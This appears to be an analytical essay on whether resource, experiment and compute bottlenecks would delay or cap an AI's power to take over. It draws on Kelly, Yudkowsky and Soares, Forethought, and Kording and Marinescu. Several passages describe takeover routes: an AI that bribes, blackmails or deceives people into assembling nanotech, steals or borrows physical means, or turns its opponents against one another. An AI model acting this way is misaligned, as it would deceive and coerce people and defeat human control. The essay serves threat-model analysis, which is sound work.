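# Do resource and experiment bottlenecks delay AI power or cap it?

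## The claim that intelligence without experiments cannot produce power

A takeover scenario describes how an artificial intelligence (AI) could gain control over people against their will. It usually starts with an AI that reasons better than any human but owns almost nothing, and ends with that AI in command of factories, weapons or a large part of the economy. Critics object that gaining control requires laboratories, machines, energy and money, which an AI doesn't get merely by being intelligent. Proponents reply that a sufficiently intelligent AI would obtain these quickly, or would manage with much less of them than people do.

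The objection can mean that a shortage of laboratories and machines would slow an AI down, or that it would permanently prevent the AI from gaining control. These two claims are easy to confuse, but their practical consequences are very different. An AI that needs ten years instead of ten days still gains control, so what matters is how people use those ten years.

### The mail-order scenario

The standard example in this dispute comes from the web page "Why Work Toward the Singularity". The Singularity Institute, a research organisation concerned with smarter-than-human AI, published it in the 2000s. "Singularity" means the point at which self-improving machines advance technology faster than people can follow. In the scenario, an AI smarter than humans takes over the internet's idle computing power within hours. In a few more hours it solves the protein folding problem, which is how to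 predict the shape a chain of amino acids will take, and then it designs its own proteins. It emails rush orders to a dozen commercial laboratories that make proteins to order. The parcels arrive two days later, and the proteins, once mixed, assemble themselves into a tiny device that the AI controls with sound. The AI uses this device to build more advanced nanotechnology, meaning machinery on the scale of molecules.

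The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) told the story at greater length in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press). In his version, the turnaround is about a week, and the AI pays, blackmails or deceives someone into receiving the vials and mixing them. He acknowledged that this was only the best route he could think of. An AI that thinks a million times faster than a person has more than 19,000 years of thinking time in a week, and he supposed it might well find a better route.

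The AI in this story has few assets, but it buys work from laboratories and couriers rather than relying on thought alone. By the web page's figures, delivery takes two days and the thinking only hours, so the physical steps already take up most of the time. The plan also requires the proteins to work on the first attempt, which is doubtful. If they fail and the AI has to learn from the failure and order again, ten rounds at two days each would take twenty days, and a hundred would take more than six months, however fast the AI thinks between deliveries.

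One step of the story has since come partly true. John Kendrew and his colleagues needed more than two decades to produce the first three-dimensional model of a protein, which they unveiled in 1958. The AI system AlphaFold2 now produces such a model in seconds, according to Harvard Medicine (2024). The bioengineer Russ Altman was more guarded, telling Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that the method works most of the time and that the user then has to check whether the result looks usable. The scenario also requires the AI to do the reverse, starting with a chemical task and finding a chain that performs it amid everything else in the vial. Although AlphaFold2 replaces years of bench work with computation, it learned to do so from protein structures that laboratories had measured over decades.

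### Kelly's essay "Thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, quoted the mail-order scenario and rejected it in *Thinkism* (2008), on his blog The Technium. He sees nothing in the universe or the human mind that would rule out an AI as smart as people or, with less certainty, a smarter one, and he thinks it very possible that one will emerge by 2045. He then imagines that people recognise such an AI on 12 February 2045, the 97th birthday of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, and says that "not much" would happen the next day.

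Kelly argues that the scenario confuses intelligence with work. He calls its adherents' belief that problems can be solved just by thinking about them smartly enough "thinkism." His main examples are curing cancer and prolonging life. He argues that no intelligence could work out how the human body functions by reading and thinking about all the existing scientific literature, because the literature does not contain enough data. In his view, someone has to run a great many experiments before anyone can form the right hypothesis.

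Kelly then explains why the experiments cannot simply go faster. Cell metabolism is slow, and a researcher who wants to know what a cell does over a month has to wait a month. In physics, the obstacle is equipment. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider, a very large structure that somebody must build. Kelly accepts that people will one day simulate a cell, and that the simulation will run much faster than the original. However, someone will still have to test the simulation against real cells, and those tests can go only as fast as the cells do. An AI must therefore act in the world to get results, and the speed of physical processes will often limit how fast it gets them.

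The point about metabolism limits the speed of a single experiment, but not how many can run at once. *Think Twice* (2013), a point-by-point reply to Kelly, emphasizes this and describes a robotic system that performs 1,536 chemical experiments simultaneously. It suggests that an AI could also make experiments smaller, quicker and better chosen, so that ten of them might yield what a lesser mind would need a thousand to discover. That ratio is a conjecture, and the reply offers no measurements to support it. Running experiments in parallel also helps little when each one depends on the result of the last, or when the effect takes years to appear. For example, observing a treatment's effect on ten-year survival takes ten years, regardless of how many patients are in the trial.

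In the collider example, what an AI can know is limited only until someone builds the collider, which would take time and a lot of money.

The argument about simulations is harder to answer, but it too has limits. A reader who commented on a later Substack copy of *Thinkism* objected that once a good digital model of some part of the world exists, experimenting on the model is thinking. *Think Twice* argues similarly that physical tests are still needed to verify a model, but an AI could then run the verified parts millions of times faster than the real thing. If that is correct, the AI has to wait for physical tests only once for each model, rather than once for each question. Kelly's argument would then fully apply only to systems that nobody has yet modelled well, which probably include his own example, the ageing body.

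Kelly also concedes that he has "no doubt that a super AI can accelerate the process of science". He hopes the acceleration will be significant, and he expects such a machine to ask questions that no human would. In *A New Kind of Mind*, Kelly (2010) expected cheap and ubiquitous AI to disrupt human life hundreds of times more than electrification did. But in "Thinkism" he denies that discoveries will come in the first minute, hour, day or year, and from this he concludes, "Because thinkism doesn't work, you can relax."

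That conclusion is stronger than the argument supports. Kelly opens the essay by promising that readers need not worry about the Singularity in their lifetime, but he doesn't estimate how long the experiments would take. They could take longer than a year and still finish within a lifetime. His test case is immortality, which arguably requires a very thorough knowledge of the human body, and taking control from people may require less. Kelly was writing about the benefits that enthusiasts expected from the Singularity, so a critic who uses his essay against takeover scenarios has to add an argument about what a takeover requires.

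### What the proponents concede

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have since accepted part of Kelly's case in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that minds thinking a thousand times faster than people would not necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster, because even very intelligent reasoners must sometimes wait for results. But they expect the wait to be shorter than it looks, since a better reasoner can learn more from existing data, devise quicker tests, or build a device that works whichever hypothesis is true.

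Their historical example is the Human Genome Project. Its planners expected it to take fifteen years and cost $3 billion. The researchers finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and they mapped most of the genome in the final two years. This is fair evidence that people who work on a bottleneck can widen it. But the project still took thirteen years, and it sped up near the end because of better equipment as well as better methods, as Kelly would have predicted.

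The two authors stay closer to the original scenario on nanotechnology itself. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, another page of the supplement, treats its development as mostly a matter of thinking, with a testing phase that need not last very long. They call this a guess and add that their case does not depend on it. The takeover story in their book does not involve atomically precise manufacturing. A critic who shows that the mail-order scenario would fail has therefore ruled out one route to power, and other routes may need fewer experiments.

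### Delay, pace ceiling and level ceiling

*Power* here means the ability to bring about outcomes in the world against opposition. It is distinct from the ability to reason well, since a mediocre general with a loyal army can have far more power than a brilliant prisoner. A *bottleneck* is an input, such as computing, laboratory time or factories, whose scarcity holds back a process even when every other input is plentiful.

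Yudkowsky and Soares give an example that can be extended to show the several ways a bottleneck can act. A shopper spends three hours buying groceries, two of them travelling on horseback and one in the store. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel time to 12 minutes, but the whole trip still takes 72 minutes, so it is only two and a half times as fast. Even an infinitely fast car could not bring the trip below one hour. This limit is a *pace ceiling*, a maximum speed of progress that no amount of added intelligence (in the example, horsepower) can raise.

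Now suppose a fallen tree blocks the road, and the shopper waits forty minutes while a crew removes it. The shopper brings home the same groceries, forty minutes late. This is a *delay*, extra time before reaching a level of power that is still reachable. Finally, suppose the shopper wants saffron and no shop within reach sells it. Neither a faster car nor a free week will help. This is a *level ceiling*, a maximum amount of power that holds however much time passes.

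The *threshold* is the level of power an AI would need to overcome the people and institutions opposing it. A level ceiling, meaning a permanent cap on the AI's power, protects those people only if it lies below the threshold. An AI that could never cure ageing or build Yudkowsky's nanotechnology might still be able to overcome its opponents.

A pace ceiling, by contrast, only delays AI power, because progress at a limited but steady speed eventually reaches any threshold. The further away the threshold is, the longer the delay. Whether the delay is long enough to protect defenders depends on their *response time*, the time they take to detect a threat, decide what to do, and put a countermeasure in place. A one-month delay is ample if they need a week, but too short if they need a year.

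The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term *decisive strategic advantage* for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that such a lead is relative to its time, since a technology that would have let its holder dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

### The order of questions

The first question about a claimed bottleneck is whether it sets a ceiling on the level of power AI can reach, and whether that ceiling is below the threshold for the outcome in question. The threshold varies by outcome, since destroying a civilisation may take less power than ruling one. If the ceiling is below the threshold, the critic is right and the remaining questions don't matter. "Thinkism" identifies no such ceiling, because every obstacle Kelly describes can be overcome with some combination of experiments,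 equipment and time.

If there is no such ceiling, the delay could last days or years, depending on whether the AI is short of computing power, has to wait on living cells or has to build factories. Kelly rules out AI gaining power in the first year, but not later.

The delay then has to be compared with the time defenders need to respond. "Thinkism" does not address this, which is a serious gap in an essay that ends by telling readers to relax. The delay helps defenders only if they notice the threat and act on it.

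In 2008 Kelly and the Singularity Institute agreed that smarter-than-human AI was possible and that it would speed up science, but they disagreed about whether the results would take days or many years. Kelly later went further, and in a 2017 essay he questioned the idea of superhuman intelligence itself.

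## Checking whether a bottleneck sets a ceiling

An AI may need a scarce input to learn something or to act on what it already knows. A chemist needs a laboratory to learn which compound works, and a fixed laboratory limits how fast the chemist learns. But a general who already has a perfect battle plan still needs soldiers, and if his army is fixed, it limits what he can ever do, however long he plans. Anyone who claims that a bottleneck will hold AI back therefore has to say whether the AI needs the missing input to learn or to act.

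### Inputs that produce knowledge

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines an example of a shortage that slows learning. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI. A *software intelligence explosion* is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress through better software while the amount of computing hardware stays fixed. Sceptics doubt that this can happen because AI researchers learn what works by running experiments, which use computing power. They argue that, past a certain point, extra AI researchers would only wait for the same chips.

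Economists have a standard formula for inputs that can partly replace one another, and Forethought uses it to put the objection into numbers:

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

K is the amount of computing power, and L is the amount of thinking that AI systems put into research. Y is the pace of AI software progress, as a multiple of today's pace. The weight a, between 0 and 1, is how much computing matters compared with thinking. The exponent r sets the *substitutability* of the two inputs, meaning how well extra amounts of one can make up for a shortage of the other. At r = 1 they replace each other perfectly. At r = 0 more of either input always raises the pace, with shrinking returns but no upper limit. Below zero the inputs are complements, and no amount of one can fully make up for a shortage of the other. Economists usually quote the *elasticity of substitution*, 1/(1 − r), which is about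 0.83 when r = −0.2 and about 0.71 when r = −0.4.

Forethought sets a at 0.5 and K at 1. If L is also 1, then Y is 1, which is today's pace. Suppose L grows without limit while K stays at 1. When r is −0.2, L^r is 1/L^0.2, which shrinks towards zero. The second term in the brackets therefore vanishes, and Y approaches 0.5^(−5) = 2^5 = 32. When r is −0.4, the limit is 2^2.5, or about 5.7. The table shows how the pace approaches these values as thinking increases.

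| Thinking (L) | Pace at r = 0 | Pace at r = −0.2 | Pace at r = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 24 | 5.6 |
| unlimited | unlimited | 32 | 5.7 |

These limits are severe. With r at −0.4, a million times as much thinking makes research less than six times as fast. But Y is a speed, so the formula limits how fast a field advances, not how far it eventually gets. If a field can sustain 32 times today's pace, it gets through a century of progress in a little over three years. At 5.7 times today's pace, that takes about 18 years.

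The height of the ceiling is also very uncertain. It equals a^(1/r) times K, so it depends on the weight a as well as on r. Forethought treats a as less important than r and keeps it at 0.5 throughout. But with r at −0.2, lowering a to 0.3 raises the ceiling from 32 to about 410, and raising a to 0.7 lowers it to about 6. A critic who quotes a single number for the maximum speed is therefore assuming values for both a and r.

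Forethought warns that nobody has tested the formula over the range a software intelligence explosion would cover. Economists have typically estimated r from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, and such an explosion would change that ratio by several powers of ten. Forethought also gives a deliberately unrealistic example, which it tentatively credits to the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which an unlimited number of AI researchers do the arithmetic of an experiment in their heads and so don't need the chips. The example shows that a strict ceiling can't be right in the extreme case, even if it describes the practical range well.

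### When ideas get harder to find

Progress in a field may slow because researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first. In AI, for instance, they have already made the one-time gains from removing duplicated text from their training data and working out how large a model should be for a given computing budget.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, describes this with an equation that economists often use for technological growth. Let A be the level of technology and R the amount of research. Then the speed at which A rises is

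dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1 − b)

The constant δ sets the scale. The exponent λ, which lies between 0 and 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. The exponent b, which Tadepalli writes as β, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If b were zero, a constant research effort would keep A growing at a constant percentage rate. The larger b is, the more research effort each further percentage gain requires.

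If research effort stays constant, the equation implies that A^b grows linearly. In suitable units, A^b = 1 + t, where t is time. A then reaches ten times its starting level after 9 units of time if b = 1, and after 99 units if b = 2. Part of this gap is due to the units, which make the field with b = 2 start at half the speed of the other. If both start equally fast, the times are 9 and 49.5. In the original units, each doubling takes twice as long as the last when b = 1 (1, 2, then 4 units) and four times as long when b = 2 (3, 12, then 48 units).

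So A has no ceiling. It passes any level one cares to name, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.

Diminishing returns also change the calculation that gave a century of progress in three years. Suppose a field's level now doubles every 25 years, a sixteenfold gain per century, but only because its research effort keeps growing. AI systems then take over and make progress 32 times as fast, but the effort stops growing because there are no more chips. If b = 1, the sixteenfold gain takes about 17 years instead of three. If b = 2, it takes about 144 years, longer than the century it would have taken with growing effort. The first doubling still comes quickly, in just over a year if b = 1 and less than two years if b = 2. An AI that needs only a modest advance over today's technology would get it soon in either case, but one that needs a very large advance might wait for generations.

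When b is large enough, a delay has the same practical effect as a ceiling, at least over any period that people plan for. At b = 10, a tenfold gain takes almost ten billion units of time. But a critic who argues that returns diminish this steeply needs evidence for the value of b, because the general observation that ideas get harder to find is also compatible with a wait of a few years.

The equation can't show whether knowledge has an upper limit, because it assumes that A can rise forever. It also describes only technological knowledge, and an AI that knows how to build a weapon still has to build it.

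### Inputs that produce power

The neuroscientist Konrad Kording makes the best-developed case for a ceiling on what intelligence can do in the world. In *Intelligence saturation*, he writes that a batter with an infinitely smart brain would still miss some balls, because arms move only so fast and muscles contract at fixed rates. Each increase in intelligence helps less with a given task, and eventually only the body matters. Kording calls this "intelligence saturation" and thinks it applies to the whole economy. For example, a hospital with perfect diagnoses still needs someone to operate, and a factory with perfect controllers still needs machines.

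The working paper behind the post, by Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, gives the argument its mathematical form. Ioana Marinescu is a labour economist. The two use the same type of production function as Forethought, but with different inputs:

Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

P is physical production, the work of bodies and machines. I is intelligence, everything someone could do remotely by processing information. Y is now the economy's output, and τ and ρ have the same roles as a and r. When ρ is negative and I grows without limit, output approaches τ^(1/ρ) times P.

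The algebra is the same as before, but the conclusion is different. Forethought uses the formula for the speed of research, and knowledge keeps adding up even when that speed is limited. Kording and Marinescu use it for what people and machines can produce at any one time, so if P stays fixed, Y stays under its limit however much time passes. If the output is power, such as the ability to win a war, that limit is a ceiling on the level of power.

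Kording and Marinescu's model shows that a ceiling exists if physical work and intelligence are complements, but it gives very little idea of where the ceiling is. Their main simulation uses a τ of 0.2 and a ρ of about −0.67, which puts maximum output at about 11 times P. They also try values of ρ from −1, where the maximum is 5 times P, to −0.1, where it is almost ten million times P. They acknowledge that nobody has measured ρ directly, and they use a figure for labour and capital in American manufacturing instead. They chose τ for illustration.

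They also cite evidence that intelligence has diminishing returns. The psychologist Lewis Terman followed children with IQs above 140, many of whom had unremarkable careers, and his study rejected two future Nobel laureates for low scores. Among the top 3% of earners, cognitive ability declines slightly as pay rises. Computers and the internet added at most one percentage point to annual economic growth. American adults surveyed in late 2024 reported time savings from generative AI that came to 1.4% across the working-age population.

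This evidence fits saturation but tests it only weakly. Terman's children and the top earners differ from other people by much less than a superhuman AI would. Gains from computers and chatbots could also be slow because firms take years to reorganise around a new tool, in which case the gains are delayed rather than capped. The survey covered early chatbots, and AI has changed a great deal since 2024. None of the findings concerns a contest against opponents, where a small advantage in planning can sometimes decide the result.

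### Whether the physical means stay fixed

The ceiling in Kording and Marinescu's model is proportional to physical means (P), so doubling P doubles the ceiling. The ceiling is permanent only if physical means cannot grow and intelligence cannot replace them. Kording and Marinescu say their limit holds for a given set of physical inputs, which leaves open how long those inputs would stay the same.

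Physical inputs are already growing. Kording and Marinescu report that capital input in the United States grew by 3.4% a year between 1987 and 2024, a rate at which it doubles about every 21 years. The ceiling rises more slowly, because physical production in their model also needs labour, and the American population grows by less than 1% a year. Slow growth in physical inputs delays AI power rather than capping it, though Kording and Marinescu reasonably describe these inputs as essentially stationary compared with AI when AI prices halve every six months. The length of the delay depends partly on how much faster AI could make factories and robots multiply.

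Kording and Marinescu also assume that machines cannot profitably replace people in physical work. They grant that robots might do so one day, and propose that the model would then divide the economy into work only people can do and work machines can do. The mathematics would stay the same, but the ceiling would now depend on the tasks that still require people, and a critic would have to show that an AI couldn't gain power without those tasks. Kording and Marinescu think machines are unlikely to replace all labour, because complex robots are expensive and regulation may raise their cost.

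A reader of Kording's post objected that if today's robots are limited mainly by their software, smarter AI will improve them nearly as fast as it improves everything else. Kording's claim that physical inputs grow slowly would then hold only while intelligence remained scarce. The reader offered little evidence for this, saying only that some exists. The objection is still useful because it can be tested by checking whether a skilled human operator could do the job by controlling a robot with today's motors and hands.

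A single AI can also raise its ceiling without waiting for the economy to grow. P in the model covers the whole economy, but an AI that wants power can buy, steal or borrow physical means that already exist, or persuade their owners to act for it. In the mail-order scenario, the AI owns no laboratory and pays for one. An AI that begins with almost nothing can therefore multiply its physical means many times over while the world's total stays the same.

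Finally, intelligence may replace physical work. If ρ is above zero, the two inputs are substitutes and the ceiling disappears, because the intelligence term grows without limit. Kording and Marinescu allow that technical progress could turn physical tasks into virtual ones and so raise ρ over time. AlphaFold2 has largely made one such task virtual, finding the structure of a protein. People and firms also adapt their methods to use more of whatever is abundant. According to Forethought, studies over longer periods tend to find values of ρ closer to zero than single-year studies do. Estimates from today's factories may therefore overstate how much physical inputs would limit an AI that had time to redesign those factories.

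Some tasks may still stay with people for good, because the law requires it or customers insist on it. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2023) calculate the economic effect in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, a report from Epoch, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. If a fraction f of tasks needs human labour and AI supplies unlimited work on all the others, people move into the tasks that need them, and output rises by a factor of f^((1 − ρ)/ρ) and then stops rising. With a quarter of tasks reserved for people and strong complementarity (ρ = −2), output rises to 8 times its original level. With a tenth reserved and weaker complementarity (ρ = −0.4), it rises to about 3,200 times that level.

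Economists call such a one-time rise a *level effect*, while a *growth effect* raises the growth rate for a long time or permanently. The calculation gives a ceiling on the level of output, since output stops rising once AI has done all it can in the tasks open to it, but even the cautious assumptions allow an eightfold rise. Erdil and Besiroglu also note that measured output may stall while other quantities, such as energy use or military strength, keep growing. For example, customers who will only accept a human therapist can hold back economic statistics without limiting the growth of a drone army.

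### Limits set by physical law

Some limits remain no matter how many resources an actor accumulates. No signal travels faster than light, and no machine produces more energy than it takes in. The only open question is how far an actor is from reaching these limits.

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates how far AI is from its physical limits in terms of *effective compute*, which is computing power adjusted for the efficiency of the software that runs on it. It estimates that better software could increase effective compute by about 13 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), better chip technology by about 6, and making more chips by about 5 with energy collected on Earth. Together that is about 24 orders of magnitude, or a factor of a trillion trillion.

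The figure for software is the weakest. Davidson and colleagues roughly estimate that a human takes 10^24 arithmetic operations to learn what an adult knows. They compare this with the 10^29 operations they expected OpenAI to use to train GPT-6, which did not exist at the time. If an operation in the model is as useful as one in the brain, which is a guess, software has at least 5 orders of magnitude to go before it learns as efficiently as a person. They then suppose that the brain itself is far from ideal, because evolution searches blindly and people spend little of their lives in focused study. So they add another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude, a range from unpublished work by Davidson. The total is 9 to 17 orders of magnitude, a range whose top is a hundred million times its bottom, and 13 is only the midpoint.

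The chip estimate is based on Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that a computer must spend to erase one bit of information. The limit allows about 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule. Davidson and colleagues assume about ten erasures for each arithmetic operation on 8-bit numbers, which gives a maximum of 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Current chips manage about 10^13, so efficiency could improve by slightly more than 6 orders of magnitude. Chips of the present kind could achieve only about 2 of these, and the rest would need a different technology. Landauer's limit doesn't apply to reversible computing, a so far mostly theoretical design that avoids erasing information, so efficiency might eventually exceed this maximum.

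For chip production, they estimate that AI now uses 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity. They suppose that AI's share could grow a hundredfold and that solar power on Earth could multiply total energy supply about 3,000 times. Together, these would increase the energy available to AI about 300,000 times, or about 5 orders of magnitude. Capturing all the sun's energy with satellites would add another 9 orders of magnitude.

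The authors call their work a rough research note, and they leave out regulation and every other human obstacle. But their conclusion holds despite large errors. Even if they have overestimated the total by 15 orders of magnitude, a billionfold increase remains.

Erdil and Besiroglu find less room for growth in the economy as a whole, though still a lot. Sunlight reaching the Earth would allow energy use to grow about a thousandfold. Cities and other built-up areas cover 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, so construction could expand more than sixtyfold. They conclude that output could grow about a hundredfold even if no one learned to use energy or land more efficiently. They find no plausible way for a fundamental physical limit, as opposed to a lack of engineering skill, to stop growth early.

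Power does not grow in proportion to effective compute. In Kording and Marinescu's formula, if physical means stay fixed and ρ is negative, all 24 orders of magnitude of growth in effective compute produce only a finite gain. The physical estimates show only that limits on computation are unlikely to be the first thing that stops AI.

### Hard computations and chaotic systems

Some problems remain hard even with enormous amounts of computing power. Suppose the best way to solve a puzzle made of on/off switches is to try every combination. Each extra switch doubles the work, so a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more switches in the same time. All 24 orders of magnitude that Davidson and colleagues estimate would add about 80 switches.

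Encryption relies on problems of this sort. If an attacker can do no better than try every key, making the key 80 bits longer cancels a trillion-trillionfold gain in computing. This is a level ceiling that favours the defender, but it is narrow. Mathematicians have not proved that there is no shortcut for breaking the best-known codes, and an attacker who cannot break a code may still steal the key or deceive the person who holds it. Many practical problems also have good approximate solutions that take far less work than the perfect one. For example, a delivery company only needs a shorter route than its competitors use, even if it isn't the shortest possible.

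Chaotic systems such as the weather limit prediction in a similar way, because a tiny error in measuring the present grows until it ruins the forecast. If errors double every two days, measurements a thousand times as precise extend a forecast by only 20 days, and measurements a million times as precise extend it by 40. No realistic improvement in instruments or intelligence would extend the forecast to years.

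This is a serious objection to any takeover story in which the AI foresees every human reaction months in advance. It is weaker against an AI that watches what happens and adjusts, as a pilot keeps an aircraft level in turbulence without predicting each gust. People who oppose the AI face the same chaos, so a limit on prediction constrains both sides. It protects people only to the extent that the AI's plan needs more foresight than theirs.

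### The technological completion conjecture

Nobody knows how to do many of the things that the laws of physics allow. The EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* describes Bostrom's hypothesis that people will eventually obtain every technological capability that those laws allow, provided that scientific and technological development does not cease. If this is true, technical obstacles other than physical limits delay what a civilisation can do but never cap it.

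The conjecture is plausible as a summary of history, since many things experts thought impossible turned out to be merely difficult. But it gives no date, so no failure up to now could refute it. It also concerns only what someone will eventually achieve, so it doesn't imply that a particular AI will get there first, or that people who want to resist that AI won't have the same technology by then.

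The conjecture applies only if development continues, and that condition matters at least as much as the conclusion. A catastrophe or a lasting government ban could end development. Development could also continue in general while people shut down the one AI that concerns them. In each case, an obstacle that would only have delayed the AI limits it permanently, because the work that would have overcome the obstacle has stopped. For example, a bottleneck that holds an AI back for twenty years caps its power permanently if people use that time to stop it. Anyone who relies on the conjecture to dismiss bottlenecks has to assume that nobody will do this.

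### Comparing the ceiling with the threshold

Even a real level ceiling prevents a takeover only if it lies below the threshold for one. Saturation alone doesn't show that it does, because an AI may already be strong enough to take over when it reaches the point where more intelligence gains it nothing.

Kording and Marinescu's formula can illustrate the comparison, with the large assumption that power in a conflict works like output in an economy. Suppose the AI has unlimited intelligence, while its opponents have balanced amounts of physical means and intelligence, so that their power equals their physical means. With the values from the main simulation, the AI's power is about 11 times its physical means, so it prevails once it has more than about 9% as much physical means as its opponents. With ρ at −1 it needs 20%. With ρ at −0.1 it needs about one ten-millionth, which a single laboratory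 might supply. The AI's power has a ceiling in all three cases, but in the third the ceiling offers people practically no protection. In the first two, people are safe as long as they keep the AI from acquiring a substantial share of the world's factories, vehicles and weapons.

The comparison changes if the opponents have advanced AI systems of their own that stay loyal to them. Both sides then get as much out of their physical resources as intelligence allows, so the side with more resources wins. Saturation therefore strongly favours whoever already holds the factories and armies, and at the outset that is people. This is probably the best use a critic can make of Kording's argument, but it depends on defenders having trustworthy AI in time.

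The threshold for takeover can also move. An AI could lower it by setting its opponents against one another, disabling their communications, or making itself so useful that they do not want to resist. Opponents could raise it by guarding the equipment an AI would need or by agreeing in advance to act together. A critic who argues that a ceiling rules out takeover has to show that the AI cannot acquire or replace the missing input, and that the ceiling stays below the threshold as both change.

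## Estimating the delay when AI research is short of computing

To test a new idea, an AI researcher trains one model with it and another without it, then compares the two. Each test occupies chips until it finishes. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 10% of its research and development computing in 2024 on final training runs and the other 90% on experiments.

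Suppose AI systems take over the research. Better algorithms let the same chips run more of these AI researchers, or more capable ones, which find even better algorithms. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes this loop and lists the computing needed for experiments among the things that may slow it. Since the number of chips stays the same, the delay depends mainly on the extent to which better thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments.

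### What AI companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this at AI companies themselves. Their data consist of 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each observation, they estimated the number of employees, average pay, the rental price of computing, and how much computing the company used for research.

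The method assumes that companies minimise their costs. When researchers become more expensive relative to chips, companies replace researchers with chips as far as they can. The elasticity of substitution measures how far the mix shifts. If it is 2.58 and the relative cost of a researcher doubles, a company uses about six times as much computing per researcher (2^2.58). If it is zero, the mix doesn't change. Computing caps the pace of research if the elasticity is below 1, but not if it is above 1.

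Whitfill and Wu obtained an elasticity of 2.58 when they measured computing directly. They then tried a second model, because the experiments may have to grow along with the AI. A training method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, so progress might depend on the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest model. They defined this number as research computing divided by training computing. The second model gave an elasticity of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra thinking does not speed up research unless the number of large experiments also rises.

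Both results come from the same history of prices. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies shifted their spending towards it, as they would if chips could replace people. But models grew so fast that a single experiment at the largest scale became more expensive relative to wages. If companies spend a growing share of their budget on something as its price rises, they probably have no good replacement for it.

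The second result depends on a very rough measurement. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that it always equalled one third of training computing, a ratio that The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier-size experiments the same in every company and every year. They acknowledge that if the true ratio changed a lot, the estimate could be badly wrong. The figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite for OpenAI imply that research computing was nine times training computing, though the two sources may define research computing differently. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the elasticity, but a disagreement this large suggests that outsiders don't know the ratio well enough to say whether it changed.

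The first result is not secure either. It falls to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu use only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculate the price of computing differently. They describe the 0.89 as qualitatively similar, but it is below 1, the threshold under which computing limits the pace of research. In the production function from the previous section, with equal weights, it implies a maximum pace of about 330 times today's. An elasticity of zero implies no speed-up, so the plausible range runs from a very strict ceiling on pace to no ceiling.

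Neither model implies a cap on the level AI can reach. Whitfill and Wu show that if the elasticity is below 1, research with a fixed amount of computing can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. They consider this condition implausible, because it would allow human researchers alone to set off an explosion. Without acceleration, algorithms still improve, but AI takes longer to reach a given level.

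### Whether better algorithms allow more experiments

Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's paper on compute bottlenecks, thinks sceptics are wrong to treat computing as the scarce input, because research needs experiments and computing is only the means of running them. If researchers make an algorithm twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. The number of experiments therefore rises as AI improves, even without new chips.

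A sceptic can answer that only near-frontier experiments count, such as those using at least 1% of a company's computing. Better algorithms do not let the company run more of these because, as Whitfill and Wu point out, they improve the experiments and the largest training run in the same proportion. If each experiment uses 1% of the company's chips, it can still run only a hundred at a time.

Davidson replies that researchers may be able to learn from smaller and smaller experiments. Whitfill and Wu's second model allows for this. If results at a thousandth of full size reliably carry over to full size, a company can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu treat that multiple as fixed, but an AI that became better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones would raise it.

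He also points to the past decade, when training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. As a result, the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments now than it could ten years ago. If these experiments were a bottleneck, he says, algorithmic progress would have slowed. This is reasonable evidence that large experiments were not strictly limiting research. It is weaker evidence about a future with fixed computing, because the largest training runs kept growing during that decade. Tadepalli cites a study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that accounts for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training contributed a factor of 2,700, and everything else contributed about 2.6, so much of the progress might never have appeared if training runs had stayed small.

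A rough calculation shows how much this disagreement matters. Suppose software efficiency now triples each year, ideas get harder to find at the moderate rate b = 1, and unlimited thinking has already pushed research to a ceiling of 32 times today's pace. Tripling in a year corresponds to a continuous growth rate of about 1.1, and 32 times that is about 35. If the number of useful experiments stays fixed, efficiency rises each year by about 35 times its starting level, but if that number grows in proportion to efficiency, efficiency compounds at a continuous rate of about 35 a year.

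| Gain in software efficiency | Time if useful experiments stay fixed | Time if they grow with efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3 months | 24 days |
| 100-fold | 2.8 years | 48 days |
| 1,000-fold | 28 years | 72 days |
| 100,000-fold | 2,800 years | 120 days |

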